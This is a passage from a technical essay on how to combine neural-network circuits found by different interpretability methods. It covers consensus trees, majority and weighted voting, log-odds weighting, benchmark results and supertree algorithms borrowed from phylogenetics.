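The tree version of the toy circuits, in which each component forms a clade with everything that feeds it, gives a different result. Only {A1, A2, B1} has a majority. The three groups for the OR gate each appear in only one tree, so even "at least half" would exclude them. The loose consensus, a related rule that Bryant also describes, does recover the gate. It keeps every clade that is compatible with all the input trees, however few of them contain it. {A3, A4, B2} qualifies because it contains the smaller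 groups found by M2 and M3 and is separate from {A1, A2, B1}. The groups {A4, B2} and {A3, B2} conflict with each other, so both drop out, leaving the correct grouping of the two gates.

This success should not inspire much confidence. Bryant defends the loose consensus by arguing that a clade is unlikely to be compatible with a random tree. That is a good argument for full trees, which have many clades that a false one could conflict with. But a circuit turned into a tree may have only two or three groups, and a false group could easily be compatible with all of them.

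### Seventy-five circuits for copying

The best published evidence for majority rule comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, although their votes come from different input conditions, not different methods. Their main task is to copy a word. The model sees five words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and must produce the target. Four of the conditions each use words from one frequency band, from rare to common, and a fifth, the control, samples words according to their frequency in the training data. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

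They then counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. The table compares the full circuits with the edges found under all five conditions, and shows how much the difference shrinks when the circuit includes every edge found under at least three conditions.

| Model | Accuracy of full circuits | Accuracy of edges found under all five | Share of accuracy kept | Gap closed by edges found under at least three |
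|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.417 | 0.295 | 71.4% | 99.3% |
| 160M | 0.922 | 0.618 | 66.9% | 100.9% |
| 410M | 0.964 | 0.514 | 53.3% | 100.9% |
| 1B | 0.931 | 0.417 | 44.7% | 105.3% |
| 1.4B | 0.879 | 0.124 | 13.7% | 105.5% |

The strict core does worse as the models get larger and is almost useless in the largest. The majority core, by contrast, slightly outperforms the full circuits in the four larger models, so the edges it leaves out did not help on balance. Bayat Makou and colleagues set the smallest model aside because it performs the task poorly even when intact, which makes its percentage unreliable.

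For this task, the majority cores seem to be cut from each condition's own circuit, since they differ between conditions, with an average overlap of 0.66 in the largest model. A second task, subject–verb agreement, gives a more direct test because the researchers pooled the five circuits from each run and kept the edges found in at least three. The resulting cores had 28 to 367 edges and averaged 99.6% to 103.8% of the original circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. The lowest figure for any single condition and run was 89%. The strict intersection again did much worse.

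Edges found under only one condition had an accuracy of 0% when run alone, but this is weak evidence against them. Everything outside the strict core also scored about 0% when run alone, including the edges found under three or four conditions, which close the gap. A set of edges without the core is only part of a circuit, so it can fail alone even if its edges contribute to a whole circuit.

The researchers also added each condition's specific edges to the strict core. Accuracy on that condition rose by 0.12 to 0.76, and accuracy on the other conditions rose by nearly as much. But in every model the increase equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuits, so the added edges probably included everything outside the core, not just the edges found under one condition. The result is still evidence against specialised circuits for rare and common words, but it does not show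 how much the single-condition edges contributed.

A better reason to distrust those edges is that only about 1% of them reappeared in all three runs, compared with 57–82% of the edges in the strict core. An independent ranking with EAP-IG also placed them near or past the cutoff set by the circuit's size. Most of them are therefore probably artifacts of the search, though some could still be real edges of OR gates that ACDC keeps in one run and deletes in the next.

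Conditions here favoured majority rule. All the circuits came from ACDC, so they shared any blind spots, and nearly every circuit could do the task alone. The model also seems to copy rare and common words by the same mechanism. Previous-token heads and induction heads, which are known to carry out copying, were concentrated in the strict core.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case with two mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In the six models that demonstrably used different components for each rule, the average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. They did not apply majority rule to these circuits, but applying it to two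 copying circuits and one table circuit would probably remove most of the table mechanism, which works almost perfectly on its own prompts.

Li and Subramani, who also counted votes across prompts, provide further evidence that strict thresholds remove too much. With EAP-IG, the components found in at least 85% of the prompts' circuits made up 61% of a typical circuit, and those found in all of them made up 38.5%. Individual neurons were far more sensitive to the threshold. Removing the neurons found on at least half of the prompts lowered accuracy by about 51 points more than removing random neurons. At a threshold of 85%, the difference was only 5 to 19 points.

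### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting majorities dates from 1785. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 1. (The theorem assumes an odd number of voters, to avoid ties.)

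Suppose that five methods each judge an edge correctly 80% of the time. The chance that at least three are right is

10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942

so the majority is right 94.2% of the time. Unanimity would find a real edge only 33% of the time.

If a majority vote were right about only 94.2% of the irrelevant edges in GPT-2 small, it would include almost 1,900 false edges in the circuit. But a method that returns a small circuit must reject most irrelevant edges. If each of the five methods wrongly selects 1% of them, and their errors are independent, three or more will agree on an average of about 0.3 false edges in the whole model. Majority rule would then keep most of the real edges and almost none of the false ones.

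The weak point is independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated" among human voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence and ways of reasoning. Discovery methods have the same problem. M1 and M3 run separately, but both include the false edge s. Methods that use the same gradient approximation or patching direction share a way of reasoning in much the same sense.

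A later version of the theorem requires voters to be independent only after their shared causes are held fixed. This makes independence easier to defend, but each voter must then be right more than half the time under every set of circumstances, including misleading ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension because the two conditions rarely hold together.

OR gates show how the tension arises in circuits. If 80% of a mechanism's edges feed AND gates or additive gates and 20% feed OR gates, then five methods that each noise one edge at a time will each find 80% of the real edges, as in the calculation above. But they all find the same 80%, so the majority also finds 80% rather than 94.2%. Fifty such methods would do no better, because they would all find the edges into AND and additive gates and miss the edges into OR gates.

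Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. For circuits, this suggests that adding similar methods can remove their random errors but not the errors they share. In the example, noising methods miss the OR edges no matter how many are added. A denoising method would find these edges, but a majority vote with the five noising methods would still exclude them.

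## Weighted votes and averaged scores

A majority vote counts every method equally, even if a method errs often or closely resembles the others. A weighted vote addresses this by giving some methods more influence. A majority vote also ignores how strong the evidence for each edge was. Averaging the methods' scores takes that strength into account, so an edge with one very high score can rank above an edge with several middling ones.

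### Averaging the scores of different methods

Mondorf and colleagues ran the most direct test of such rules in their entry to the MIB benchmark contest. They merged the scores of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG by taking the mean, weighted mean, maximum or minimum. One version of EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted inputs, and the other blends activations inside the model.

Suppose three methods give one edge scores of 0.9, 0 and 0, and another edge 0.4 each. The mean and the minimum rank the second edge higher, while the maximum ranks the first higher. Mondorf and colleagues point out that the maximum acts like a union of circuits, since one high score is enough, and the minimum like an intersection. With signed scores, this holds only for edges that help the right answer. If two methods give a harmful edge −3 and −0.1, the maximum is −0.1, so the edge's combined score is close to zero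 unless every method gives it a strongly negative score.

The mean did best. Mondorf and colleagues give no figures for the other three rules, so the size of its lead is unknown.

The contest used two measures. Mueller and colleagues define both from f(Cₖ), the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that perform the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, penalises any departure from the full model, so lower is better. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. The table shows the results on the contest's private test set.

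| Method | CPR: GPT-2 small, IOI | CPR: Qwen-2.5, IOI | CPR: Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone (baseline) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Mean of the three EAP-type scores | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG scores | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Mean of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

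MIB measures CPR and CMD on different circuits, because it ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. If the circuits were the same, a CPR of 1.83 would imply a CMD of at least 0.83.

Averaging the three EAP-type scores brought no overall gain, because it helped on both IOI tasks but lost as much on the multiple-choice questions. Adding Edge Pruning raised the average to 1.83, but Edge Pruning alone had already reached 1.75. About two thirds of the improvement over EAP-IG therefore came from adding a better method, and one third from combining it with the others. Mondorf and colleagues had also tuned Edge Pruning's settings to minimise CMD minus CPR on validation data, which may account for part of its lead.

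The multiple-choice figures are noisy. Arad and colleagues list only 50 questions in each test set for that task, compared with 1,000 prompts for IOI, and the mean of the three scores had a CPR of 0.79 on the private set but 0.99 on the public one. The evidence for averaging is better on IOI. In Qwen-2.5, the benchmark's published baselines are 0.26 for EAP and 1.63 for each version of EAP-IG. Averaging the three methods' scores gave 1.83 on the public set, even though EAP did poorly on its own.

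An unweighted mean can give one method more influence than another when their scores are on different scales. Edge Pruning's masks run up to 1, and a single edge's estimated effect on the logit difference is usually a small fraction of that, so Edge Pruning could dominate the average even if nobody chose to give it more weight. Mondorf and colleagues list their equal weights as a limitation and suggest adaptive ones.

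### What the contest could not test

All three EAP-type methods estimate the effect of noising one edge, so averaging them can at best recover that effect exactly. But the effect itself can be misleading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the regular name movers in GPT-2 small had an effect of only 0.14, because other heads compensated. When they averaged over experiments that held some of the later heads at their clean values, the effect was 1.16. Averaging EAP-type scores will not correct this kind of error. Methods with less in common, such as EAP-IG and RelP, would provide a harder and more informative test of averaging.

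The measures also give little weight to small circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that both integrals measure circuit size on a linear scale, so the range from 1% to 2% of the model counts no more than the range from 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking has recovered the behaviour. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges get 5% of the total weight. In GPT-2 small, 5% is about 1,600 edges, and nearly every circuit that researchers have tried to explain is within that size.

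CPR and CMD measure performance, and a circuit can perform well without containing the right edges. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance, then checked how well each method ranked the true edges. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives about 0.5. EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81. Exact patching of one edge at a time scored 0.28, although it had the best CMD of any method on GPT-2 small, 0.02. The two results for exact patching come from different models, and it used fewer prompts because it is slow, so the contrast is only suggestive.

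Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a neural network to recognise circuit edges from examples of known circuits. They compared it, on the same models, with Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask that preserves the model's behaviour. On 16 new cases, the trained network found the true edges about as well as the edge version of Subnetwork Probing and better than the node version, but both versions scored better than it on CPR and CMD. Comparing CPR and CMD scores therefore cannot show whether averaging brings a circuit closer to the true mechanism.

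### The best weights for independent methods

If the aim is to decide which edges are real, probability theory gives the weights. Let sᵢ be the sensitivity of method i (the chance that it selects a real edge) and cᵢ its specificity (the chance that it rejects an edge that is not real). Let π be the share of edges that are real.

1. Before any votes, the odds that an edge is real are π/(1 − π).
2. Method i selects a real edge with probability sᵢ and an irrelevant one with probability 1 − cᵢ. By Bayes' rule, its selection multiplies the odds by sᵢ/(1 − cᵢ).
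3. It rejects a real edge with probability 1 − sᵢ and an irrelevant one with probability cᵢ, so its rejection multiplies the odds by (1 − sᵢ)/cᵢ.
4. If the methods err independently, all these factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds = log(π/(1 − π)) + Σ log(sᵢ/(1 − cᵢ)) + Σ log((1 − sᵢ)/cᵢ)

The first sum runs over the methods that selected the edge and the second over those that rejected it. A method that did not examine the edge adds nothing. If wrongly keeping an edge is as bad as wrongly dropping one, the best rule is to keep the edge when the total is above zero.

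Each method thus has two weights, one for selecting and one for rejecting, and they can differ a great deal. Here are three invented methods:

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Adds if it selects | Adds if it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.999 | +6.2 | −0.7 |
| Typical | 0.8 | 0.99 | +4.4 | −1.6 |
| Generous | 0.9 | 0.9 | +2.2 | −2.2 |

The strict method's selections are strong evidence that an edge is real, but its rejections are weak evidence against an edge because it misses half of the real ones. An ordinary vote gives selections and rejections equal weight.

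The rules from the last two sections are special cases. If no method ever misses a real edge (s = 1), a rejection adds minus infinity, and the best rule is the intersection. Bach proved that intersecting works for the Lasso under this condition. If no method ever selects a false edge (c = 1), a selection adds plus infinity, and the best rule is the union. Counting votes is enough when all methods have the same error rates, but the number of votes required depends on those rates and on π.

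Suppose that 300 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges matter for a task and that every method performs like the typical one in the table. Before any votes, the log-odds that an edge matters are −4.7. With five methods, an edge with three votes has a 99.5% chance of mattering and an edge with two votes has a 33% chance, so the best rule is to keep edges with a majority. With four methods, an edge with two votes has a 71% chance, so the best rule is to keep ties as well rather than require a majority.

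### Where the error rates could come from

These weights require values for s and c. One way to estimate them is to run each discovery method on a model built to contain a known circuit and count the method's errors. Tan and colleagues describe how such models are made for InterpBench, a collection they extended. A compiler turns a program written in a language of transformer-like operations into transformer weights. A second transformer then learns to carry out the same computation with the same circuit, but with weights more like those of an ordinary model.

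Such benchmarks usually report recall, which is the same as sensitivity, and precision, the share of selected edges that are real. Specificity follows from the two:

1 − c = s · (1 − precision)/precision · π/(1 − π)

When circuits from Tan and colleagues' trained network could be no larger than the true ones, their median recall was 0.462 and their median precision was 0.534. The median true circuit had 5.7% of the edges. Combining these medians gives rough estimates of 0.976 for specificity, +2.9 for the weight of a selected edge and −0.6 for the weight of a rejected one. The network's median AUROC was 0.946, so a method with an excellent ranking score can still miss more than half of the true edges in a small circuit.

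Rates from these models may not carry over to language models. The largest of the 16 test cases had 1,520 edges, about a twentieth of GPT-2 small's total. A compiled program is also unlikely to compute the same thing twice, and many discovery methods handle redundancy worst, so their sensitivity could be lower in a natural model. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models like those they tested.

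The other option is to estimate the rates from the votes themselves. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979, for cases in which several doctors assess the same patients and nobody knows the right answers. Applied to a vote table, it works like this:

1. Give each edge a provisional probability of being real, such as its support.
2. Estimate each method's sensitivity as the share of the (provisionally) real edges that it selected, and its specificity in the same way, counting an edge with probability 0.75 as three quarters of a real edge.
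3. Use these rates in the log-odds formula to compute a new probability for every edge, and set π to the average of the probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

At least three methods are needed, because two produce only four vote patterns, which are too few to determine two sensitivities, two specificities and π.

The procedure assumes that methods agree because they are right, and shared errors break that assumption. On the toy network, the false edge s and the real edges o1 and o2 all start with a probability of 0.5. After one round, s rises to 0.61, while o1 and o2 fall to 0.37 and 0.43. M1 and M3, which both selected s, agree with the other methods often enough to look reliable. M4, which found the whole OR gate, looks unreliable because the three noising methods outvote it. Further rounds widen the gap. The procedure ends by accepting M1's circuit, which includes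 s but omits the OR gate, and giving M1 a perfect score.

Seven edges are unrealistically few. If the network also contained a thousand edges that all four methods reject, all four would appear to have very high specificity, and any edge with two votes would look real. The procedure would then accept all seven edges. It would recover the OR gate but still include s, now with near certainty, because two methods with such high apparent specificity would seem very unlikely to make the same mistake by coincidence.

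*CauTion* (2026) takes a related approach to causal discovery, where algorithms infer from data which variables influence which. When all the algorithms agree about a pair of variables, it treats their answer as known and calibrates on it. On a network of 76 variables, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of the 2,850 pairs and were right about 99.6% of these, which still leaves about 11 errors. Most pairs in a sparse network also have no link, and algorithms can agree that a link is absent without being good at finding one. The same would hold for circuits, where every method rejects nearly every edge.

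### Weighting families of methods

Shared errors also cause trouble when the rates are correct. If a researcher runs the typical method twice under two names, the formula adds 4.4 twice for what is one piece of evidence. For averaged scores there is a standard correction. If k scores have errors of equal size and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

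k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent scores. Five methods with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and however many such methods join, they never reach the value of two.

Nobody can measure ρ without knowing the true circuit, since two methods' scores may correlate because both are right. A cruder remedy is to group methods that share an intervention, an approximation or a data set into families, give each family the same total weight, and split that weight among its methods. The gate analysis of Chen, Yang and colleagues suggests separating noising from denoising methods first. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also combines circuits from the two directions to recover complete gates.

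In the toy network, M1, M2 and M3 then have a sixth of the vote each, and M4 has half. An alternative is to group the methods by prompts. M1 and M3 used the same flawed set, so they would share a third, and M2 and M4 would have a third each. (Both calculations are illustrations, not published tests.)

| Edges | Equal votes | Noising and denoising weighted equally | Prompt sets weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
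| a1, a2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| o1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| o2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| d1, d2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Either grouping separates s from the real edges, which equal votes could not do, but the result now depends on the threshold. When noising and denoising have equal weight, requiring more than half of the vote keeps the OR gate and drops the AND gate, so the circuit outputs 1. Requiring at least half recovers exactly the six true edges, and the circuit outputs 2.

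The a-edges only just pass, because only the noising family can find them and that family holds exactly half of the vote. If M1 had missed a1, the edge would have scored 1/3, the same as s. The o-edges are safer because M4 alone holds half of the vote. This is worrying, because "at least half" then accepts every edge that M4 selects, including any mistakes. With these four methods, the rule gives the union of M4's circuit and the intersection of the three noising circuits.

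An equal split between the two families isn't essential. If M4's weight is w and the noising methods share the rest, the scores are

a-edges: 1 − w

o-edges: (1 + 2w)/3

s: 2(1 − w)/3

For any w between 1/4 and 1/2, "more than half" also recovers exactly the true circuit. At w = 0.4, for example, all the gate edges score 0.6 and s scores 0.4. M4's vote has to count for more than an equal share because it is the only method of its kind, but for less than half because a larger share could outvote all the other methods together. That range depends on the toy network's particular errors, so a researcher with a real model could not work it out in advance. Adding a second denoising method would be more useful than fine-tuning the weight, since it would add evidence about M4's selections.

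### A test on gene networks

Nobody can check a pooled vote against the true circuit of a natural language model, but biologists have run a comparable test. Many programs try to infer from measurements of gene activity which genes are controlled by which transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on or off. Like circuit discovery methods, these programs often disagree. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) compared 35 such methods in the DREAM5 contest, using three networks with known links: one from the bacterium *E. coli*, one from yeast and one simulated.

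They then pooled the predictions of the 29 contest entries by giving each link its average rank across the methods. Using ranks avoids incompatible scales but discards how far apart two scores were. The pooled network came first on the simulated data, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast. No single method did well on all three, so the pooled network had the best overall score.

The methods fell into four clusters that largely matched their mathematical approaches, and members of a cluster tended to predict the same links. Pooling three methods from different clusters worked better than pooling three from the same cluster. The clusters also had different weaknesses. Methods based on correlation were good at finding loops in which one factor controls a gene both directly and through a second factor, while regression methods were better at simple chains. This difference is the closest parallel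 to the one between noising and denoising methods. Marbach and colleagues suggest balancing the weights of the clusters, but they did not test it.

They also tested 53 new links in *E. coli* by experiment and found support for 23. For a factor that controls the production of purines, which cells need all the time, the experiments supported 10 of 12 predictions. For a factor that acts only in the presence of the sugar rhamnose, they supported none, and none of the data came from cells exposed to rhamnose. All 29 methods had worked from the same data, so pooling their results could not supply information missing from that data. The false edge s has the same cause on a smaller scale.

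Poor methods do limited harm if they are few. Marbach and colleagues found that the pooled network tolerated having up to about 20% poor methods. Hase, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Harnessing Diversity towards the Reconstructing of Large Scale Gene Regulatory Networks*. They pooled 38 methods on the same data and compared average ranks with a rule that gives each link its kth-best rank. With k = 1, a link needs a high rank from only one method, as in a union. With k = 38, every method has to rank the link highly, as in an intersection.

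| Rule | Overall score, all 38 methods | Overall score, ten best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Best rank from any method (k = 1) | 10.4 | 74.9 |
| Average rank | 30.2 | 56.2 |
| Best single method | 40.3 | 40.3 |

With all 38 methods, averaging did worse than the best single method, and the union-like rule did very badly, because several weak methods ranked many false links highly. A rule requiring five to seven methods to rank a link highly did about as well as the best single method. With only the ten best methods for each network, the order reversed, and the union-like rule did best by a wide margin. This fits the log-odds formula, in which selection by one method should be enough to accept an edge only if the methods rarely select false edges.

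However, Hase and colleagues needed the known links to pick the ten best methods, whereas a researcher can measure diversity without them. Among those ten methods, pairs with very different scores did better than pairs with similar scores, with a median of about 48 to 50 under the union-like rule. *Improving gene regulatory network inference and assessment* likewise recommends a selective pool when the true network is unknown, because its stronger methods became worse when merged with weaker ones. For circuits, this is a reason not to add every available variant of EAP to a vote merely because it takes little compute.

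### Intersection or weighted vote

Which rule is better depends on what each kind of error costs. Let a false edge cost A and a missed real edge cost B. Keeping an edge with probability p of being real risks a loss of (1 − p)A, and dropping it risks a loss of pB. The best rule therefore keeps the edge when

log-odds > log(A/B)

and a researcher who particularly wants to avoid false edges should raise the threshold. The intersection is the extreme case. The next table shows how much that extreme costs for five independent methods with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99, when 300 of GPT-2 small's edges are real.

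| Votes required | Real edges kept, of 300 | False edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (intersection) | 98 | 0.000003 |
| 4 | 221 | 0.002 |
| 3 (majority) | 283 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 298 | 32 |
| 1 (union) | 300 | 1,578 |

Requiring four votes instead of three avoids a third of a false edge on average and loses 61 real ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false edge is about 195 times as bad as a missed one. Going from four to five is worthwhile only if a false edge is tens of thousands of times as bad. With two methods instead of five, the intersection looks far more reasonable. It keeps 192 real edges and about three false ones, whereas the union would keep 640 false ones.

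Whether a false edge or a missed edge does more harm depends on the claim. A false edge does much more harm if someone wants to say that a particular head helps to produce the word "Mary" and will spend weeks studying it. An intersection gives that person a short list that is mostly right. But if the claim is that a circuit is the whole mechanism, or that disabling it will remove the behaviour, a missed edge is worse, because one overlooked backup makes the claim false. A weighted vote with a low threshold is better than an intersection for that purpose.

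These figures hold only if the methods make independent errors. If all five are noising methods, no threshold will remove the false edges they share or restore the OR edges they all miss. If a denoising method is added, the intersection drops every edge that only one family can find, while a vote weighted by family can keep it. On the toy network, the intersection gave an output of 0, and the weighted vote gave 2 with a threshold of "at least half" but 1 with "more than half". Researchers should therefore fix the families, weights and threshold before looking at the votes, because otherwise it is too easy to choose the ones that return the expected circuit.

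## Supertrees for methods that examine different parts of the model

The toy methods all examined the same seven edges, but real methods often examine different parts of a model. One may score only attention heads, another may score heads and MLP blocks, and a third may score learned features.

For single edges and components, the ? entry in the vote table keeps unexamined units from counting as rejected. Without it, three methods that score only heads would outvote two others on every MLP block.

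Groups of components are harder to combine, because a method may have examined only some members of a group. Biologists have the same problem with groups of species. *The (Super)Tree of Life* (Bininda-Emonds, Gittleman and Steel, 2002) describes a tree of 90 mammal groups, most of them families, that combines 430 smaller trees. Only ten of the 90 had data for more than 45% of the groupings in those trees.

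The combined tree, called a supertree, is built from smaller trees that cover different but overlapping sets of species. Each small tree must share at least two species with the rest. Joining a circuit of features to a circuit of heads therefore requires first translating one into the units of the other.

### Three methods and five components

Nobody appears to have published a supertree of circuits, so this example is invented. N1 and N2 are name mover heads, S1 and S2 are S-inhibition heads, and M is an MLP block. Three methods group components that behave alike, for instance when they are disabled, and each method's groups form the clades of a rooted tree.

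| Method | Components examined | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| X | N1, N2, S1, S2 | {N1, N2} and {S1, S2} |
| Y | N1, S1, M | {S1, M} |
| Z | N1, S2, M | {N1, M} |

X scores only heads, so it says nothing about M. Y and Z are slower and test three components each.

Any two of the three results fit on one tree, but no tree fits all three, so comparing circuits two at a time would miss the conflict. X and Y fit together only if M joins the S heads, and X and Z fit together only if M joins the N heads, but no tree can do both. Y and Z fit on a tree that groups M with S1, then adds N1 and finally S2.

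### BUILD

Aho and colleagues published an algorithm in 1981, now called BUILD, that determines whether a set of rooted trees fits together. If it does, BUILD constructs a tree that contains them all. For components, it works like this:

1. List all the components.
2. Draw a line between two components if some method put them both in a group that leaves out a third component on the list, which that method also examined.
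3. Make a new group of all the components that the lines connect, directly or through others.
4. If everything on the list is in one group, stop, because the inputs conflict. Otherwise repeat the procedure inside each new group, looking only at its members.

With X and Z alone, the lines are N1–N2, S1–S2 and N1–M, which give the groups {N1, N2, M} and {S1, S2}. No method grouped two of N1, N2 and M and placed the third outside that group, so the first group has no further structure. The search ends with a tree that contains both results.

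Neither method examined N2 and M together, yet every tree that fits both X and Z contains the group {N1, N2, M}. Such inferences are the main thing a supertree can add to a vote. However, BUILD can also return a group that the inputs allow but do not support, as Bininda-Emonds and colleagues show in one case.

Adding Y draws the line S1–M, which connects all five components in a chain, N2–N1–M–S1–S2, so BUILD stops without a tree. A later version, MinCutSupertree, resolves such conflicts by cutting the lines with the least support. Here only one method supports each line, so there is no reason to prefer one cut to another. The algorithm cuts all four lines, and no groups remain.

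### Matrix representation with parsimony

The most widely used supertree method accepts conflicting inputs. Baum and Ragan each proposed it in 1992, and it is called matrix representation with parsimony (MRP). Parsimony means preferring the tree that explains the data with the fewest changes. The steps are as follows:

1. Give every group that a method found its own column.
2. In that column, write 1 for each member of the group, 0 for every other component the method examined, and ? for every component it did not examine.
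3. Add a row of zeros for an imaginary component that lies outside every group. This fixes the root.
4. Search for the tree on which the columns need the fewest changes in total.
5. Remove the imaginary component. If several trees tie, take their consensus.

The matrix for the example has four columns:

| Component | X: {N1, N2} | X: {S1, S2} | Y: {S1, M} | Z: {N1, M} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
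| N2 | 1 | 0 | ? | ? |
| S1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| S2 | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 |
| M | ? | ? | 1 | 1 |
| Root | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The count of changes for one column starts at the root with 0 and moves towards the tips. Each branch on which the value switches adds one change, and a ? takes whichever value leads to fewer changes. The column needs one change, on the branch that leads to the two 1s, if the tree keeps them together and apart from the 0s, and two changes if the tree separates them.

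Four columns need at least four changes, but a tree with only four would fit all three methods, and BUILD has shown that no such tree exists. The minimum is therefore five. Of the 105 possible trees with two branches at every fork, seven reach it:

| Position of M | Number of trees | Group that costs a second change |
|---|---|---|
| With N1, with N2, or beside the pair | 3 | Y's {S1, M} |
| With S1, with S2, or beside the pair | 3 | Z's {N1, M} |
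| With S1, next to {N1, N2}, and S2 outside them all | 1 | X's {S1, S2} |

No group appears in all seven trees, so their strict consensus is a star. It loses {N1, N2} and {S1, S2}, although no single method contradicted either group. A majority consensus would keep both, because {N1, N2} appears in five trees and {S1, S2} in four. But those counts depend on how many positions M can take, so they do not measure how many methods support a group.

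MRP does better when the inputs agree. *Phylogenetic inference based on matrix representation of trees* (Ragan, 1992) reports that parsimony fully recovers a single tree from its matrix. If several inputs are compatible, the shortest trees are exactly those that contain every input. *Supertree Construction* (2018) reports that simulations have generally found MRP among the most accurate supertree methods.

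Finding the shortest tree is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is both fast and certain to succeed on every input, so biologists use programs that may miss it. Too many ? entries can also stall the search. In *A supertree of Northern European macromoths*, the program never got past the first of 1,000 planned repetitions, apparently because the input trees had too few species in common.

### Dropping the component that moves

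The seven trees differ mostly in where they place M. Biologists handle such rogue species with reduced consensus, which Mark Wilkinson developed in the 1990s. This method removes the unstable species from the finished trees and then takes the consensus of what is left.

Without M, the first six trees become identical, with the groups {N1, N2} and {S1, S2}. The seventh groups N1 with N2, then adds S1 and finally S2. The strict consensus therefore contains {N1, N2} but not {S1, S2}. Even with M removed, the seventh tree separates S1 from S2 because Y puts M nearer to S1 than to N1, and Z puts M nearer to N1 than to S2. Together, these placements imply that S1 is nearer to N1 than to S2, which contradicts X.

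Deleting M from the matrix before the search would restore both groups. But Y and Z would then have only two components each, too few to provide any information about grouping, so the result would be the same as X's.

Reduced consensus works better if the methods disagree only about M. If Z had examined S1 instead of S2 and still found {N1, M}, Y and Z would directly contradict each other about the same three components. There would be six shortest trees, three with M among the N heads and three with M among the S heads. Dropping M would restore both groups.

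A species has one true position on the tree, so an unstable position usually means that the evidence is poor. But a component of a circuit may really belong to two groups, for example because it sends information to both, and a tree cannot show this. A researcher who drops M from the tree should therefore keep it in the circuit and investigate it, since it may connect the two groups.

### What no supertree method can guarantee

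Some limits apply to every possible method. Steel, Dress and Böcker (2000), in *Simple but Fundamental Limitations on Supertree and Consensus Tree Methods*, proved that no method for combining trees without a root can always return a single tree and meet three conditions:

- The order of the input trees makes no difference.
- Renaming the species only renames them in the result.
- If some tree contains all the inputs, the method returns such a tree.

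Böcker (2004), in *Unrooted Supertrees*, gives the proof with three input trees, each of which divides four species into two pairs:

12 | 45  34 | 61  56 | 23

Exactly two trees of the six species contain all three inputs. Swapping the names of species 2 and 6, and those of species 3 and 5, turns the inputs into 16 | 43, 54 | 21 and 32 | 65, which is the same set in a different order. But the swap also turns each of the two trees into the other. The first condition requires the method to return the same tree as before, and the second requires it to return the other one, so the method must violate one of the conditions.

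Böcker also describes a collection of 40 such inputs, covering 43 species, that fits 1,024 different trees. The only division all these trees share separates one pair of species from the rest. A program that returned only one of the trees would not show that the others also fit.

The theorem does not apply to rooted trees, because the root acts as an extra species that every input tree shares. BUILD meets all three conditions for rooted trees. The theorem therefore does not apply to groups of components that have the model's output as their root, but two other limits still do.

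Bininda-Emonds and colleagues show that no supertree method can always keep every relationship that at least one input supports and none contradicts, though this seems a reasonable goal. Suppose four interpretability methods examine the same five components, and each finds a single pair: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. The first two pairs imply that 1 and 2 are closer to each other than to 5, and that 2 and 3 are as well. The last two imply that 3 and 4 are closer to each other than to 1, and that 4 and 5 are as well. None of the four methods contradicts any of these statements, but no tree can satisfy them all.

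The second limit arises only when the inputs cover different species. Steel and Velasco (2014), in *Axiomatic opportunities and obstacles for inferring a species tree from gene trees*, list four conditions for a method:

- It returns a tree for any set of inputs.
- If all the inputs are the same tree, it returns that tree.
- Removing an input with only one or two species, all of which appear in other inputs, changes nothing.
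- Removing some species from the finished tree gives the same tree as removing them from the inputs first, or a more detailed version of it.

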